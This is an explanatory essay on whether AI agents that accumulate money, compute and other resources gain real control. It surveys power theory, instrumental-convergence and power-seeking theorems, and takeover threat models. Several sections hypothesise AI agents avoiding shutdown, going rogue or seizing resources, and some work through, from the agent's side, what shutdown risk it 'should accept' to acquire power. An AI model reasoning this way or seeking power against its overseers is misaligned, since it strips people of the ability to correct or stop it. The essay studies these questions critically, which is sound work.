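# Whether AI agents that accumulate resources and compute gain real control

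## What it means to hold resources, to hold a claim, and to have control

A central question in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, is whether an AI system could gain power by building up money, computers and other assets. The question mainly concerns *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting through tools, accounts or machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants commented on, adds in its glossary that such systems adapt as their task unfolds and work with little or no human oversight.

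Money and machines help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might gather them whatever its goal is, and might end up with so much that people can no longer overrule it. The usual reply is that a bank balance is an entry in a bank's records, and the bank can stop honouring it. Each argument is accurate for some holdings. Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between having resources, having a claim on other people's services, and determining what happens.

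A *resource* is anything an agent can use for many different goals, such as money, energy, equipment or compute. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also count information and human cooperation as resources, and they warn that more resources do not automatically bring better results. Most of the other resources depend on human cooperation. For example, people run the grid that supplies electricity, and money buys things because people accept it.

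*Compute* is processing capacity, mainly specialised chips together with the power and buildings they need. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, explains why compute is unusual among an agent's resources by comparing it with food. A person can't work without eating, but eating more doesn't let them follow two trains of thought at once. An agent stops altogether without compute, but with more of it the agent can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and keep more in memory. This makes compute about the most useful thing an agent could gain, and it also gives whoever can withhold compute leverage over the agent.

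For an AI agent that accumulates resources, the relevant kind of control is *control over outcomes*, the ability to determine what happens, including when others would prefer something else. People, companies and governments have this ability to varying degrees, and the open question is how much of it an AI agent would gain from its holdings. AI safety researchers mostly use "control" in a different sense, to mean people monitoring AI systems after release and intervening when necessary.

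### Three ways to measure power

Political scientists have long argued over a version of this problem, with countries in place of AI agents. Hart (1976), in *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations*, sorted their attempts to measure power into three kinds, which measure control over resources, control over actors, and control over events and outcomes.

Resources are the easiest to measure, since soldiers, steel and money can be counted, but the counts can be badly misleading. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, gives the example of Nigeria, whose measured GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014 when statisticians revised their methods. The revision did not make the country nearly twice as powerful. Kitchen compares a resource to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, with an effect that depends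 on the drinker and the setting.

A resource suited to one contest may be useless in another. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, compares the loser to someone who held a great bridge hand but was playing poker. Some assets even become liabilities. Baldwin observes that threatening the voters of New Haven with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a race for mayor. Money is a partial exception because it can buy almost anything on sale, including computing time for an AI agent, so someone who expects accumulated money to be broadly useful has a fair point. But much of what people care about controlling isn't for sale, and Baldwin insists that politics has no equivalent currency.

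*The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) gives the standard account of control over actors, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers.

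Dahl put this as a subtraction. Let w be something A does and x some response by B. The amount of A's power is then

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a professor's threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 percent, the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1 percent, a professor who only asks has no power over it. Resources enter Dahl's scheme as the *base* of power, which here is the professor's right to fail a student. He calls the base inert because someone has to use it, through a threat or a promise for example, before it changes anyone's behaviour. Dahl confined his definition to relations among people, but the same arithmetic works when an AI agent holds the power.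 The definition doesn't require the agent to intend the result, so it can be applied without settling whether the agent has intentions.

Hart preferred to measure control over events and outcomes, mainly because he thought only this approach accounts for interdependence and collective action. He also considered it more general, and better for both describing and judging the world. His example is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. A member that raised its price alone would lose buyers, but the members together can raise it. An analyst who looked at one exporter and one customer at a time would miss this. The analyst has to start from the event, a rise in the oil price, and ask who shares control over it.

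Another reason to start from outcomes is that an AI agent that can operate a machine by itself may bring something about without getting any person to do anything. Dahl's definition does not cover that case. The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work Lukes and Haglund (2005) examine in *Power and Luck*, distinguishes *outcome power*, the ability to bring things about, from *social power*, the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. An agent uses social power when it pays for a service.

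Outcomes are easy to misread, though. Dahl worried about a senator who takes no position on a bill until the result is clear and then votes with the winners. The voting record would make this chameleon look like one of the most influential senators. Brian Barry, another theorist whom Lukes and Haglund discuss, used *luck* to mean the chance of getting what one wants without trying, and measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. An AI agent whose every purchase goes through may also be lucky rather than powerful. Nobody objected to those purchases, so they don't show what would have happened if somebody had.

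Lukes and Haglund think, with some reason, that this line of argument can go too far. Dowding had called business owners "systematically lucky" when governments protect their interests without being asked. Lukes and Haglund answer that owners constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, since a government's chances of re-election depend on how the economy does. A large holding can thus shape what others do without any deliberate effort by its holder, and the absence of a visible contest proves little about whether the holder has control.

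### Claims and direct control

A *withdrawable claim* is a holding that is useful only while another party honours it. Bank balances, rental contracts and passwords to another company's services are all withdrawable claims. *Direct control* is the ability to use a thing without anyone else's continuing consent. A robot with a charged battery has direct control over its own movement for a few hours, assuming nobody can command it remotely, but it then needs someone else's electricity to recharge.

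Legal ownership is separate from direct control. A thief driving a stolen car controls it without owning it, and someone who has lost the keys to their flat still owns it but can't get in until a locksmith comes.

Claims can be valuable. Most of what rich people own consists of claims on banks, companies and tenants, and those claims hold up well because courts enforce them and refusing to honour them is expensive. A claim that nobody can refuse without serious loss is sometimes worth more than direct control of something fragile. Whether a claim would survive a determined refusal depends on who is refusing and what they would lose by it.

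### A million dollars and a year of computing

Suppose an AI agent needs a group of machines in a data centre to run for a year and has $1 million in an account, enough to cover the bill. At least five parties must keep doing their part for the machines to run.

| Party | What it has to keep doing | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the money | Keep the balance and release it on request | Every payment, by freezing the account |
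| Payment firm | Carry money from the account to the machine owner | One route for payments; the balance stays where it is |
| Machine owner | Give the agent access and leave the machines on | The computing itself, at once |
| Electricity supplier | Power the building | Everything in the building, other customers' work included |
| Repair staff | Replace failed parts and keep the cooling going | Nothing on the first day; capacity shrinks as parts fail |

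A court or government could pressure any of the five. The table omits courts and governments because the machines can run without them.

Suppose each of the five parties has a 95 percent chance of doing its part all year, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. Now suppose that when a party drops out, the agent can find a substitute four times out of five, quickly enough that the machines never stop. Each link then fails 1 percent of the time instead of 5, and the chance of a full year rises to about 0.95. Without the money, the chance would be zero. If we apply Dahl's subtraction to an event instead of a person's response, the million dollars therefore gives the agent a score of about 0.95 for this outcome, which looks like a great deal of control.

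An AI agent's control over rented compute depends on the machine owners' willingness to keep serving it. If they all decide to drop the agent, the compute it can use falls to roughly zero, even though its account still holds whatever money is left. In that case, the assumption that the parties act independently fails. A bank that drops a customer over a missing document doesn't affect the customer's standing elsewhere, but a public alarm about a dangerous AI agent would reach the bank, the payment firm and every data centre in the same week.

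Four questions about any holding come out of the example:

1. Who must act, or go on acting, for the holding to have an effect?
2. Who can stop it, and what would stopping cost them?
3. Can the agent replace a party that stops?
4. Which effects last after the party has withdrawn?

Baldwin argues that a country's dependence on imported oil lies in what it would give up by going without it, not in the price it pays. By that standard, the bank in the example hardly depends on the agent, since it would lose only one customer's fees. The electricity supplier has more at stake, because cutting off the building would also hit customers who aren't involved in the dispute. The machine owner's dependence varies with how the agent pays. If the agent pays monthly, the owner forgoes the remaining rent by stopping. If the agent pays for the whole year in advance, it no longer needs the bank or the payment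 firm, but the owner loses its main reason to continue. The prospect of a refund, a lawsuit or a bad reputation is then what restrains the owner.

Replacement can blunt a refusal, and Hart collected cases in which it did. Iceland moved trade from Britain to the Soviet Union in 1953, Cuba moved trade from the United States to the Soviet Union in 1959–60, and Albania moved trade from the Soviet Union to China in 1961, each after an attempt at economic sanctions. Rhodesia simply took the loss between 1966 and 1968, and went on resisting pressure to give its black population equal treatment. The first three countries had a rival power willing to step in. An agent that loses its data centre needs something similar, an owner elsewhere who either doesn't share the objection or doesn't know about it. (Taking the loss is a harder option for a system that stops when its compute does, unless it also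 runs somewhere else.)

Shutting down an agent's machines ends its use of them but may not undo what it has already done with them. If the owner switches the machines off after eight months, a service that answers customers' questions ends that afternoon, but software that the agent wrote and thousands of people have since installed stays installed. The same concern appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose definition of losing control of AI depends on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

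### Control of what, and how much

"Extremely costly" is a matter of degree, and so is control. An agent might keep its machines running against the owner's wishes for an hour or for a month, and its chance of managing either can range from zero to near certainty. Baldwin's handbook chapter *Power and International Relations* describes several ways in which power can vary. Scope is which aspects of others' behaviour an actor can affect, domain is how many others it can affect, and weight is how reliably it does so. Baldwin also includes the costs to both sides. An actor can gain on one of these dimensions while losing on another, and there is no agreed way to combine them into a total.

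Dahl compared his own power over students with that of the New Haven police. He could get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail. The police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought one could not say who had more power unless one was willing to treat the two tasks as comparable.

How much control an AI agent has with a million dollars depends on what it is trying to do. It has perhaps a lot of control over whether a group of machines keeps running while nobody objects, but possibly none over whether they run for one more day after the owner has decided against it. If it wants a town council to approve a new data centre, the size of its balance is little guide to its control unless we also know what the council members want and who else is lobbying them.

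## Why resources are expected to bring power: the formal arguments

Money and machines help with almost any goal, an idea that AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*. So even if an agent's control depends on what it is trying to do, we can say something about the value of its resources without knowing its goal.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) both argued along these lines. Bostrom called something a convergent instrumental value if having it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney lists the usual candidates, including survival, resources, information and keeping one's options open, and suggests that many if not all of them are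 forms of power.

Bostrom's definition combines the claim that resources would help almost any agent with the claim that agents will therefore pursue them. The first is relevant to whether accumulated resources bring control, while the second, which needs much more argument, is relevant to whether an AI agent would accumulate them in the first place.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed what they describe as the first formal theory of these tendencies. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process* with a finite number of states, where each action takes the agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at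 every step, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent.

To find how much power a state s gives, draw a goal R at random and work out V*(s), the largest discounted total of rewards the agent could collect from s onwards if it always acted perfectly. Subtract R(s), the reward for being in s already, because the agent can no longer affect that. Then average over many random goals and rescale, so that the total doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient:

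POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single random draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If the agent can visit the other state but has to come straight back, POWER is about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because it can spend at most half its time in the other state.

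These numbers depend on how we sample the goals, so Turner and colleagues also proved a result that holds for any rewards. Consider every way of reshuffling a list of rewards among the states. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, everything the agent could do from state B has a counterpart among the things it could do from state A. Then A has more POWER than B in at least as many reshuffles as B has more than A. This is because whenever a list of rewards gives B more POWER, swapping the rewards of B's states with those of their counterparts produces a list that gives A more. Under further conditions on which states the agent can reach, heading for A is also the best move in at least as many reshuffles as heading for B.

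In this count, shutdown is optimal less often than avoiding it because modellers usually represent it as a single state with no exit. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and values them at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown ranks highest in only two of the six possible orders, so a patient agent would avoid it in the other four.

These results do not yet deal with money or machines. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they did not prove it, and they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. One of their smaller results suggests that some resources add little POWER. If an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which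 is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent that could immediately replace a dollar would therefore lose almost no POWER by spending it. The gains that matter on this measure are those that would be slow or impossible to recover.

### More options, if the old ones stay free

Tarsney works in a more general setting. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and it may value the outcomes in any way. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a *lottery*. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

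An elementary inequality does much of the work here. Let S be the set of lotteries an agent can choose from now, and T a larger set that contains all of S. For any utility function u, which is a number for how much the agent values each outcome,

max u over T ≥ max u over S.

The agent can always ignore the new options, so they can't lower the best result available to it. But the inequality holds only if every old option remains available and gets no worse. Acquiring resources often breaks this condition. An agent that spends a month earning money can't spend the same month on its goal, and a person who becomes rich or famous may lose the option of a quiet private life. Tarsney accepts that most if not all real choices close off some options.

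Tarsney distinguishes four ways in which a position A can give more power than a position B, and proves what each implies for an agent with a random goal. "Random" here means that we favour no outcome in advance and rule out no set of preferences except complete indifference. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption.

| Notion of power | A gives more power than B when | Choice of an agent with a random goal |
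|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others too | More likely A than B |
| Interiority | A extends B's set of lotteries in every direction | A, almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely A as B |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we relabel the outcomes | More likely A than B |

Tarsney thinks that money, energy and compute can increase power in the demanding sense of interiority, because they improve an agent's chances at whatever it attempts. He admits that this is quite idealised. If a large balance doesn't improve an agent's chances with a town council, for example, it doesn't extend the agent's options in every direction.

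The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose 2024 work Tarsney discusses, objects that results like these are trivial if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, since power in that sense is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent that stands to gain power in the sense of interiority will accept some risk of a bad outcome to get it, provided the risk is small enough. I think this reply is fair as far as it goes, but its importance depends on how small the risk has to be.

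### Positions that nobody can rank

Many pairs of positions can't be compared on any of the four notions, and Tarsney proves that no better definition would avoid this. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each.

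Which of the two positions an agent prefers depends on its goals. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the position that lets it rule out an outcome, because this guarantees it a good outcome, while the other position gives it about a 92 percent chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the position that lets it make an outcome more likely, because this gives it a 25 percent chance of getting what it wants instead of 11 percent. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would choose. So no complete ranking of positions by power can also predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

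The same difficulty arises with real resources. An AI agent might have to choose between a cash reserve that protects it against one particular failure and chips that make one ambitious project much more likely to succeed. Which of these gives the agent more power depends on what it wants.

Whether an agent will seek power is easier to predict when the power available is absolute or close to it. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility could do better. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and would tempt most such agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very large downsides. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about how AI agents will behave in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people come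 nowhere near absolute power.

The theory's strongest prediction applies to an agent with a good chance at near-absolute power, but the theory doesn't show that accumulating a million dollars, or a billion, would give an agent that chance.

### Would agents actually seek power?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates the two halves of Bostrom's definition, that an agent would find power useful and that it will pursue power. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Showing that an agent would find power useful does not show that it will pursue power at the expense of everything else it values, let alone that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the argument for catastrophe requires.

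The objection is good, but it doesn't make resources any less useful. The money in a bank, for example, would be useful even to a person who would never rob the bank.

Thorstad also objects to counting reshuffled goals. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and under most reshuffles of the correct moral values, something other than helping would be best. Yet nobody concludes from this that a decent person will probably harm her. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) calls such reshuffling "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the reshuffled values, and designers are trying to prevent that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that this may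 be hard.

Thorstad grants that designers don't always succeed. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. In environments with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks more capable systems with broader training are much less prone to such mistakes, and points out that the language model GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do over weeks of work, but he seems right that examples involving very simple agents can't settle how capable ones will behave.

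I think his best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, all connected to each other and with no way out. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would enter Dreamland rather than stay in the real world. Perhaps they really would, and then their designers would have an easy way to neutralise them. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown loses its support.

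The same applies to wealth. A balance of $1,000,001 makes possible some states that $1,000,000 does not, but the two balances are worth practically the same under almost any goal. More options mean more power only to the extent that the options differ in ways somebody might care about.

Gallow's results, as Thorstad reports them, are narrower than Bostrom's claim. If we assume little about how designers will shape AI agents, Gallow finds convergence only on preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might not even preserve options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. This applies especially to an agent whose wealth consists of claims that others can withdraw. If it removed the people who run the banks and the data centres, its balance and its rental contracts would become worthless, unless it had another way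 to get their work done.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI agents will have random goals or anything close to them, and he concedes to critics that such agents may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. An agent might also be averse to seeking power, in which case nothing would be certain to attract it. But if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than a fondness for it, so the agent might still lean towards power on balance. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

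### What the models assume about other people

The critics and the defenders mostly discuss the agent's motives. Another gap in the theory matters more for the question of control: it includes almost no reaction from other people to what the agent does.

Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another friend proposed. By his definition, every one of them has absolute power over the order, because it depends on what a person could bring about given the other people's dispositions. Brian Barry, who measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome, would have said that none of the friends had shown any power. If the friends became stubborn as soon as one of them started taking advantage, the absolute power would vanish, although nothing about that person had changed.

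An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources more directly than Turner's, but it has the same gap. As Thorstad describes it, the model divides the universe into regions, and the agent allocates resources among them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will strip that region whenever doing so yields a net gain it can use elsewhere. If it cares only up to some limit c, it will still take the region's resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds c. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a large weight, and then the agent would move resources into it instead.

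Nobody in the region fights back, also. A fixed rule determines what happens there next, based only on the region's present condition and the agent's actions. A modeller could write some resistance into the rule, but the inhabitants would not have aims of their own or learn from what the agent did elsewhere.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, ran experiments that add a second agent. Two simulated agents, one standing for a human and one for an AI system, move around a grid of nine squares. The human agent first learns the best way to pursue its goal alone. The AI agent then learns the best way to pursue its own goal, given how the human agent behaves. Harris repeats this for many pairs of goals and computes each agent's POWER at every combination of positions.

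When the two goals are always identical, the agents' POWER is identical too, and the human agent is better off when the AI agent stands in the central square, where it has the most options. When the goals are unrelated, this reverses, and the human agent's POWER is lowest when the AI agent has the most options, so the agents end up competing over positions. Harris found this general tendency in the settings he tested, which gives some support to the worry that an AI agent's gain can be a person's loss even when the agent isn't trying to harm that person.

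But the human agent's behaviour is fixed from the moment the AI agent starts to learn, so it never blocks the AI agent's path, bargains with it or shuts it down. Harris chose this set-up to represent an AI system that learns far faster than people do, and it may be a reasonable approximation in that case. We can't use it to predict what happens when a bank or a data centre notices an agent's growing balance and decides to intervene.

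### When a reaction cancels the gain

A simple calculation gives a baseline for judging how much a reaction can matter. Suppose an agent can bring about either of two outcomes, and acquiring a resource would let it choose among five. Suppose also that the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The chance that n draws all fall below x is x^n, so the expected best of n draws is n/(n + 1). The agent can therefore expect 0.667 with two outcomes and 0.833 with five. If nobody reacts to the agent acquiring the resource, it is worth 0.167 to the agent on average.

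Now suppose that acquiring the resource leads people to shut the agent down with probability q. Shutdown is a single outcome, so its expected value is 0.5. Acquiring the resource pays on average when

(1 − q) × 0.833 + q × 0.5 > 0.667,

which holds only when q is below one half.

The shutdown risk an agent should accept falls quickly as the agent becomes better off. An agent that already has five outcomes and could get ten should accept a risk of no more than about 19 percent. The acceptable risk rises with the potential gain. If the agent with two outcomes could gain near-absolute power, with a best outcome worth almost 1, it should accept a risk of up to about 67 percent, which fits Tarsney's view that near-absolute power is a special case.

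The averages don't show how much agents differ. If the values of five outcomes are random, the best outcome is one of the three new ones for only 60 percent of agents. The other 40 percent gain nothing from the resource, and if they knew this beforehand, they would have no reason to take any risk to get it.

People may also react more strongly the more an agent takes. Suppose the chance of shutdown starts at zero and rises by five percentage points for every outcome the agent adds to its original two. Its expected result climbs from 0.667 to a peak of 0.786 with six outcomes and then declines. With fifteen outcomes it is 0.653, so the agent would have done better to acquire nothing. The rule that more options are never worse fails here because each added option raises the chance of shutdown.

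These figures assume that people are able and willing to shut the agent down, which won't always be true, and they leave out rivals gathering resources at the same time. They do show that a resource's value to an agent depends on more than the resource itself.

### Chances and alternatives

Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller version of this reasoning in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks that people, including himself in some earlier work, have left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In his view, we have to compare an AI system's best plan for "going rogue" with its best plan that doesn't involve this, rather than just show that it has some incentive to seek power. Going rogue here means seeking power in ways that people did not intend and would object to.

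The comparison depends on the AI system's chance of success, p, and on four judgements that it makes about its options. It has to weigh how much it wants the power (G), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (I), how it would fare after a failed attempt (F), and how good its best alternative is (N). In a simplified form, going rogue is worthwhile when

p × (G − I) + (1 − p) × F > N.

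Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50 percent chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose she values the money and the life that comes with it at 100, less 20 for the wrongdoing, being caught at 0 and her present job at 60. Attempting the theft is then worth 40 to her, which is less than her job, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success exceeded 75 percent. If she hated her job and valued it at only 30, she would steal even with a 50 percent chance.

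The shutdown calculation is a special case of this, where the agent has no inhibitions and failure means shutdown. In that calculation, an agent that knows the better of its two present outcomes is worth 0.95 to it, but knows nothing about the three new ones, should turn down the resource whenever the risk of shutdown is above about 0.8 percent. An agent whose present options are already good has little reason to gamble, even though more resources would still "help" it in the sense of the option inequality.

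Whether acquiring resources helps an agent also depends on how much time it has. Carlsmith points out that an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from hacking into extra compute, but may not have time to do it. Some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, leave much more time to accumulate resources and benefit from them.

When takeover is very easy, most of these complications disappear. An AI system that is almost certain to succeed needn't worry about failure, and if it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for having the power is then enough reason to take it. Carlsmith believes that much of the classic case for alarm assumes takeover is this easy, and that the case is considerably harder to make otherwise. He finds it disturbingly plausible that a first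 superintelligent system would be able to take over this easily if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast, but he doesn't think it's obvious, because people could use other capable AI systems that already existed to keep it in check.

An AI agent with $1 million in a bank account is far from that position today. Its success depends on people who can refuse to serve it, and it may have good ways to pursue its task with the compute its operators already provide. Carlsmith compares the situation to crime, which societies prevent partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. His hope of avoiding a single dominant system depends on other powerful AI systems, but those might also seek power, together or separately.

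## Whether a larger share of resources brings a larger share of control

If powerful AI systems are to keep one another in check, as Carlsmith hopes, it matters how many resources each side has. The simplest guess is that control is proportional to resources, so an AI agent with 1 percent of the world's money, machines and energy would determine about 1 percent of what happens. A respectable argument supports something close to this guess, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet.

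### Copying the other side

Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), imagines that unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, hold 1 percent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99 percent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If every group is as good at acquiring influence as the AI systems, by symmetry each should end up with the same amount of influence, and people together should have about 99 percent of it.

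The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous one that would give the group a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence that is useful for many purposes. The word "stealing" is slightly misleading, because people who waited to copy each move would always be a step behind. The assumption is only that if a good strategy exists for the AI system, a good one exists for people too.

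The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's games, each player picks an action, and fixed rules turn the actions into shares that add up to 1. Some unknown fact about the world may also affect the shares. The rules treat all players alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. Suppose that 99 of 100 players form a coalition and the remaining player has settled on a strategy, which may involve chance. If each coalition member independently plays the same strategy, all 100 players, including the outsider, have an expected share of one hundredth. The coalition doesn't need to know anything about the unknown fact or coordinate better than the outsider does.

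The guarantee is weaker than proportional for smaller majorities. A coalition of 60 players facing 40 can form only one full group of 40 to match the other side, which guarantees it half of the total. The 20 remaining players don't raise that guarantee, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no better guarantee exists.

In some games, a majority gains far more than this. In one of Taylor's examples, every player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split everything. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers and a coalition of 51 players secretly agrees on one at random. Each of the 49 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, and one who guessed correctly would share the total with at least 51 others. Together the outsiders, who are 49 percent of the players, expect less than 0.1 percent of the total. So no strategy can guarantee a minority more than a negligible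 share in every such game.

All these shares are expected values, so an AI agent that is certain to keep 1 percent of the economy has the same expected share as one with a 1 percent chance of taking over everything. Most people would find the second agent far more alarming.

### Where copying fails

Taylor's own reservation is that people may not know how to copy a rival's strategy. The right way to gather resources depends on circumstances such as location, so a strategy has to be general enough to work in another player's situation. If an agent earns money by running 10,000 copies of itself overnight, 10,000 office workers can't imitate it unless they have comparable AI systems.

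This is why Christiano's assumption depends heavily on solving the alignment problem, or how to build AI systems that do what people want. If people can't trust their most capable systems, the unaligned ones have an advantage in thinking that nobody else can copy. Christiano also lists failures that could occur even if people solved this problem. People are physically fragile, so an AI system could threaten to kill them, perhaps with a pandemic, while they might have no equivalent threat in return. People also care about the present and will spend resources on it that an AI system with distant goals would save.

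Christiano thinks that this last difference would give unaligned systems only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, replied in the comments on Christiano's post that people could still lose much of the future's potential value this way. Dai also saw a tension in the scheme, because an AI system that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, and users commonly fail to adopt a complicated strategy because they don't understand it well enough. Christiano answered that users needn't approve each business decision. They could ask for something as broad as acquiring influence that they can use later, and leave the details to the system.

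In the same discussion, Christiano described another possible failure that is especially relevant to accumulation. People might hand resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and the 99 percent would then shrink without any contest.

Secrecy could also undo the symmetry, because a majority that doesn't know it has a rival has no reason to look for the rival's strategy and copy it. But people who do know may have a better option than copying, since a majority acting together could shut the unaligned systems down. Taylor's guarantee leaves out this option, which can give a majority more than a proportional share of control.

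### When size counts for more, or less

Economists who study lobbying, litigation and war often describe such struggles with a *contest success function*, which turns what each side puts in into its chance of winning. In the most common form, party i's chance is

p_i = R_i^m / (R_1^m + R_2^m + … + R_n^m),

where R_i is the amount of resources that party i commits and m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. With m = 1, chances are proportional to resources. With a larger m, a modest lead is worth more than its proportion.

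An AI agent with 1 percent of all resources has the following chances if everyone commits everything.

| m | Against one united rival with 99% | Against 99 separate rivals with 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |

With m = 2, the agent's chance of winning against a united rival is 1/(1 + 99²), or about 1 in 10,000. If the 99 rivals compete separately, each is only as strong as the agent, so the agent's chance is 1 in 100, about a hundred times higher.

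Division among rivals matters even more once the agent has grown. If the agent holds 10 percent of all resources and m is still 2, its chance of winning against a single rival with 90 percent is about 1.2 percent. Against 90 rivals with 1 percent each, its chance is 100/(100 + 90), or about 53 percent.

The formula counts what each side puts into the contest, which may be much less than what it owns. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled this difference by having each side divide its resources between producing and fighting, with the contest determining how they share everything they produce. His main result, which he named the *paradox of power* in 1991, is that the poorer side often ends up with a larger share than it started with. The poorer side loses little by producing less and can gain a lot from what the other side produces, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting.

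Take a version with m = 1, an agent that has 1 unit and people who have 99. The agent does best by putting its whole unit into the contest. If people put in F units, they produce 99 − F and can expect to keep

F/(1 + F) × (99 − F).

People expect to keep the most at F = 9, when they keep an average of 81 of the 90 units they produce. The agent then has a 10 percent chance of winning, ten times its share of resources, because lowering that chance further would use more units than it saved. With m = 2, people do best by committing about 5.7 units, which leaves the agent a chance of about 3 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if they committed everything.

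Hirshleifer found that the paradox weakens as contests become more decisive. It also depends on the richer side weighing the conflict against other uses of its resources. People who thought they might permanently lose everything would be unlikely to stop at 9 units out of 99. An agent must also be able to use its holdings in the contest, which is doubtful for claims that the other side can withdraw, such as a bank balance in a conflict with the bank.

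### When wealth decides who can take wealth

In Hirshleifer's model, fighting uses up resources. In the 2000s, the economist J. S. Jordan studied a more extreme case, which he called a *pillage game*. In this game, a group can take whatever it likes from any less powerful group without using up resources or taking any risk. In the simplest version, a group's power is its total wealth.

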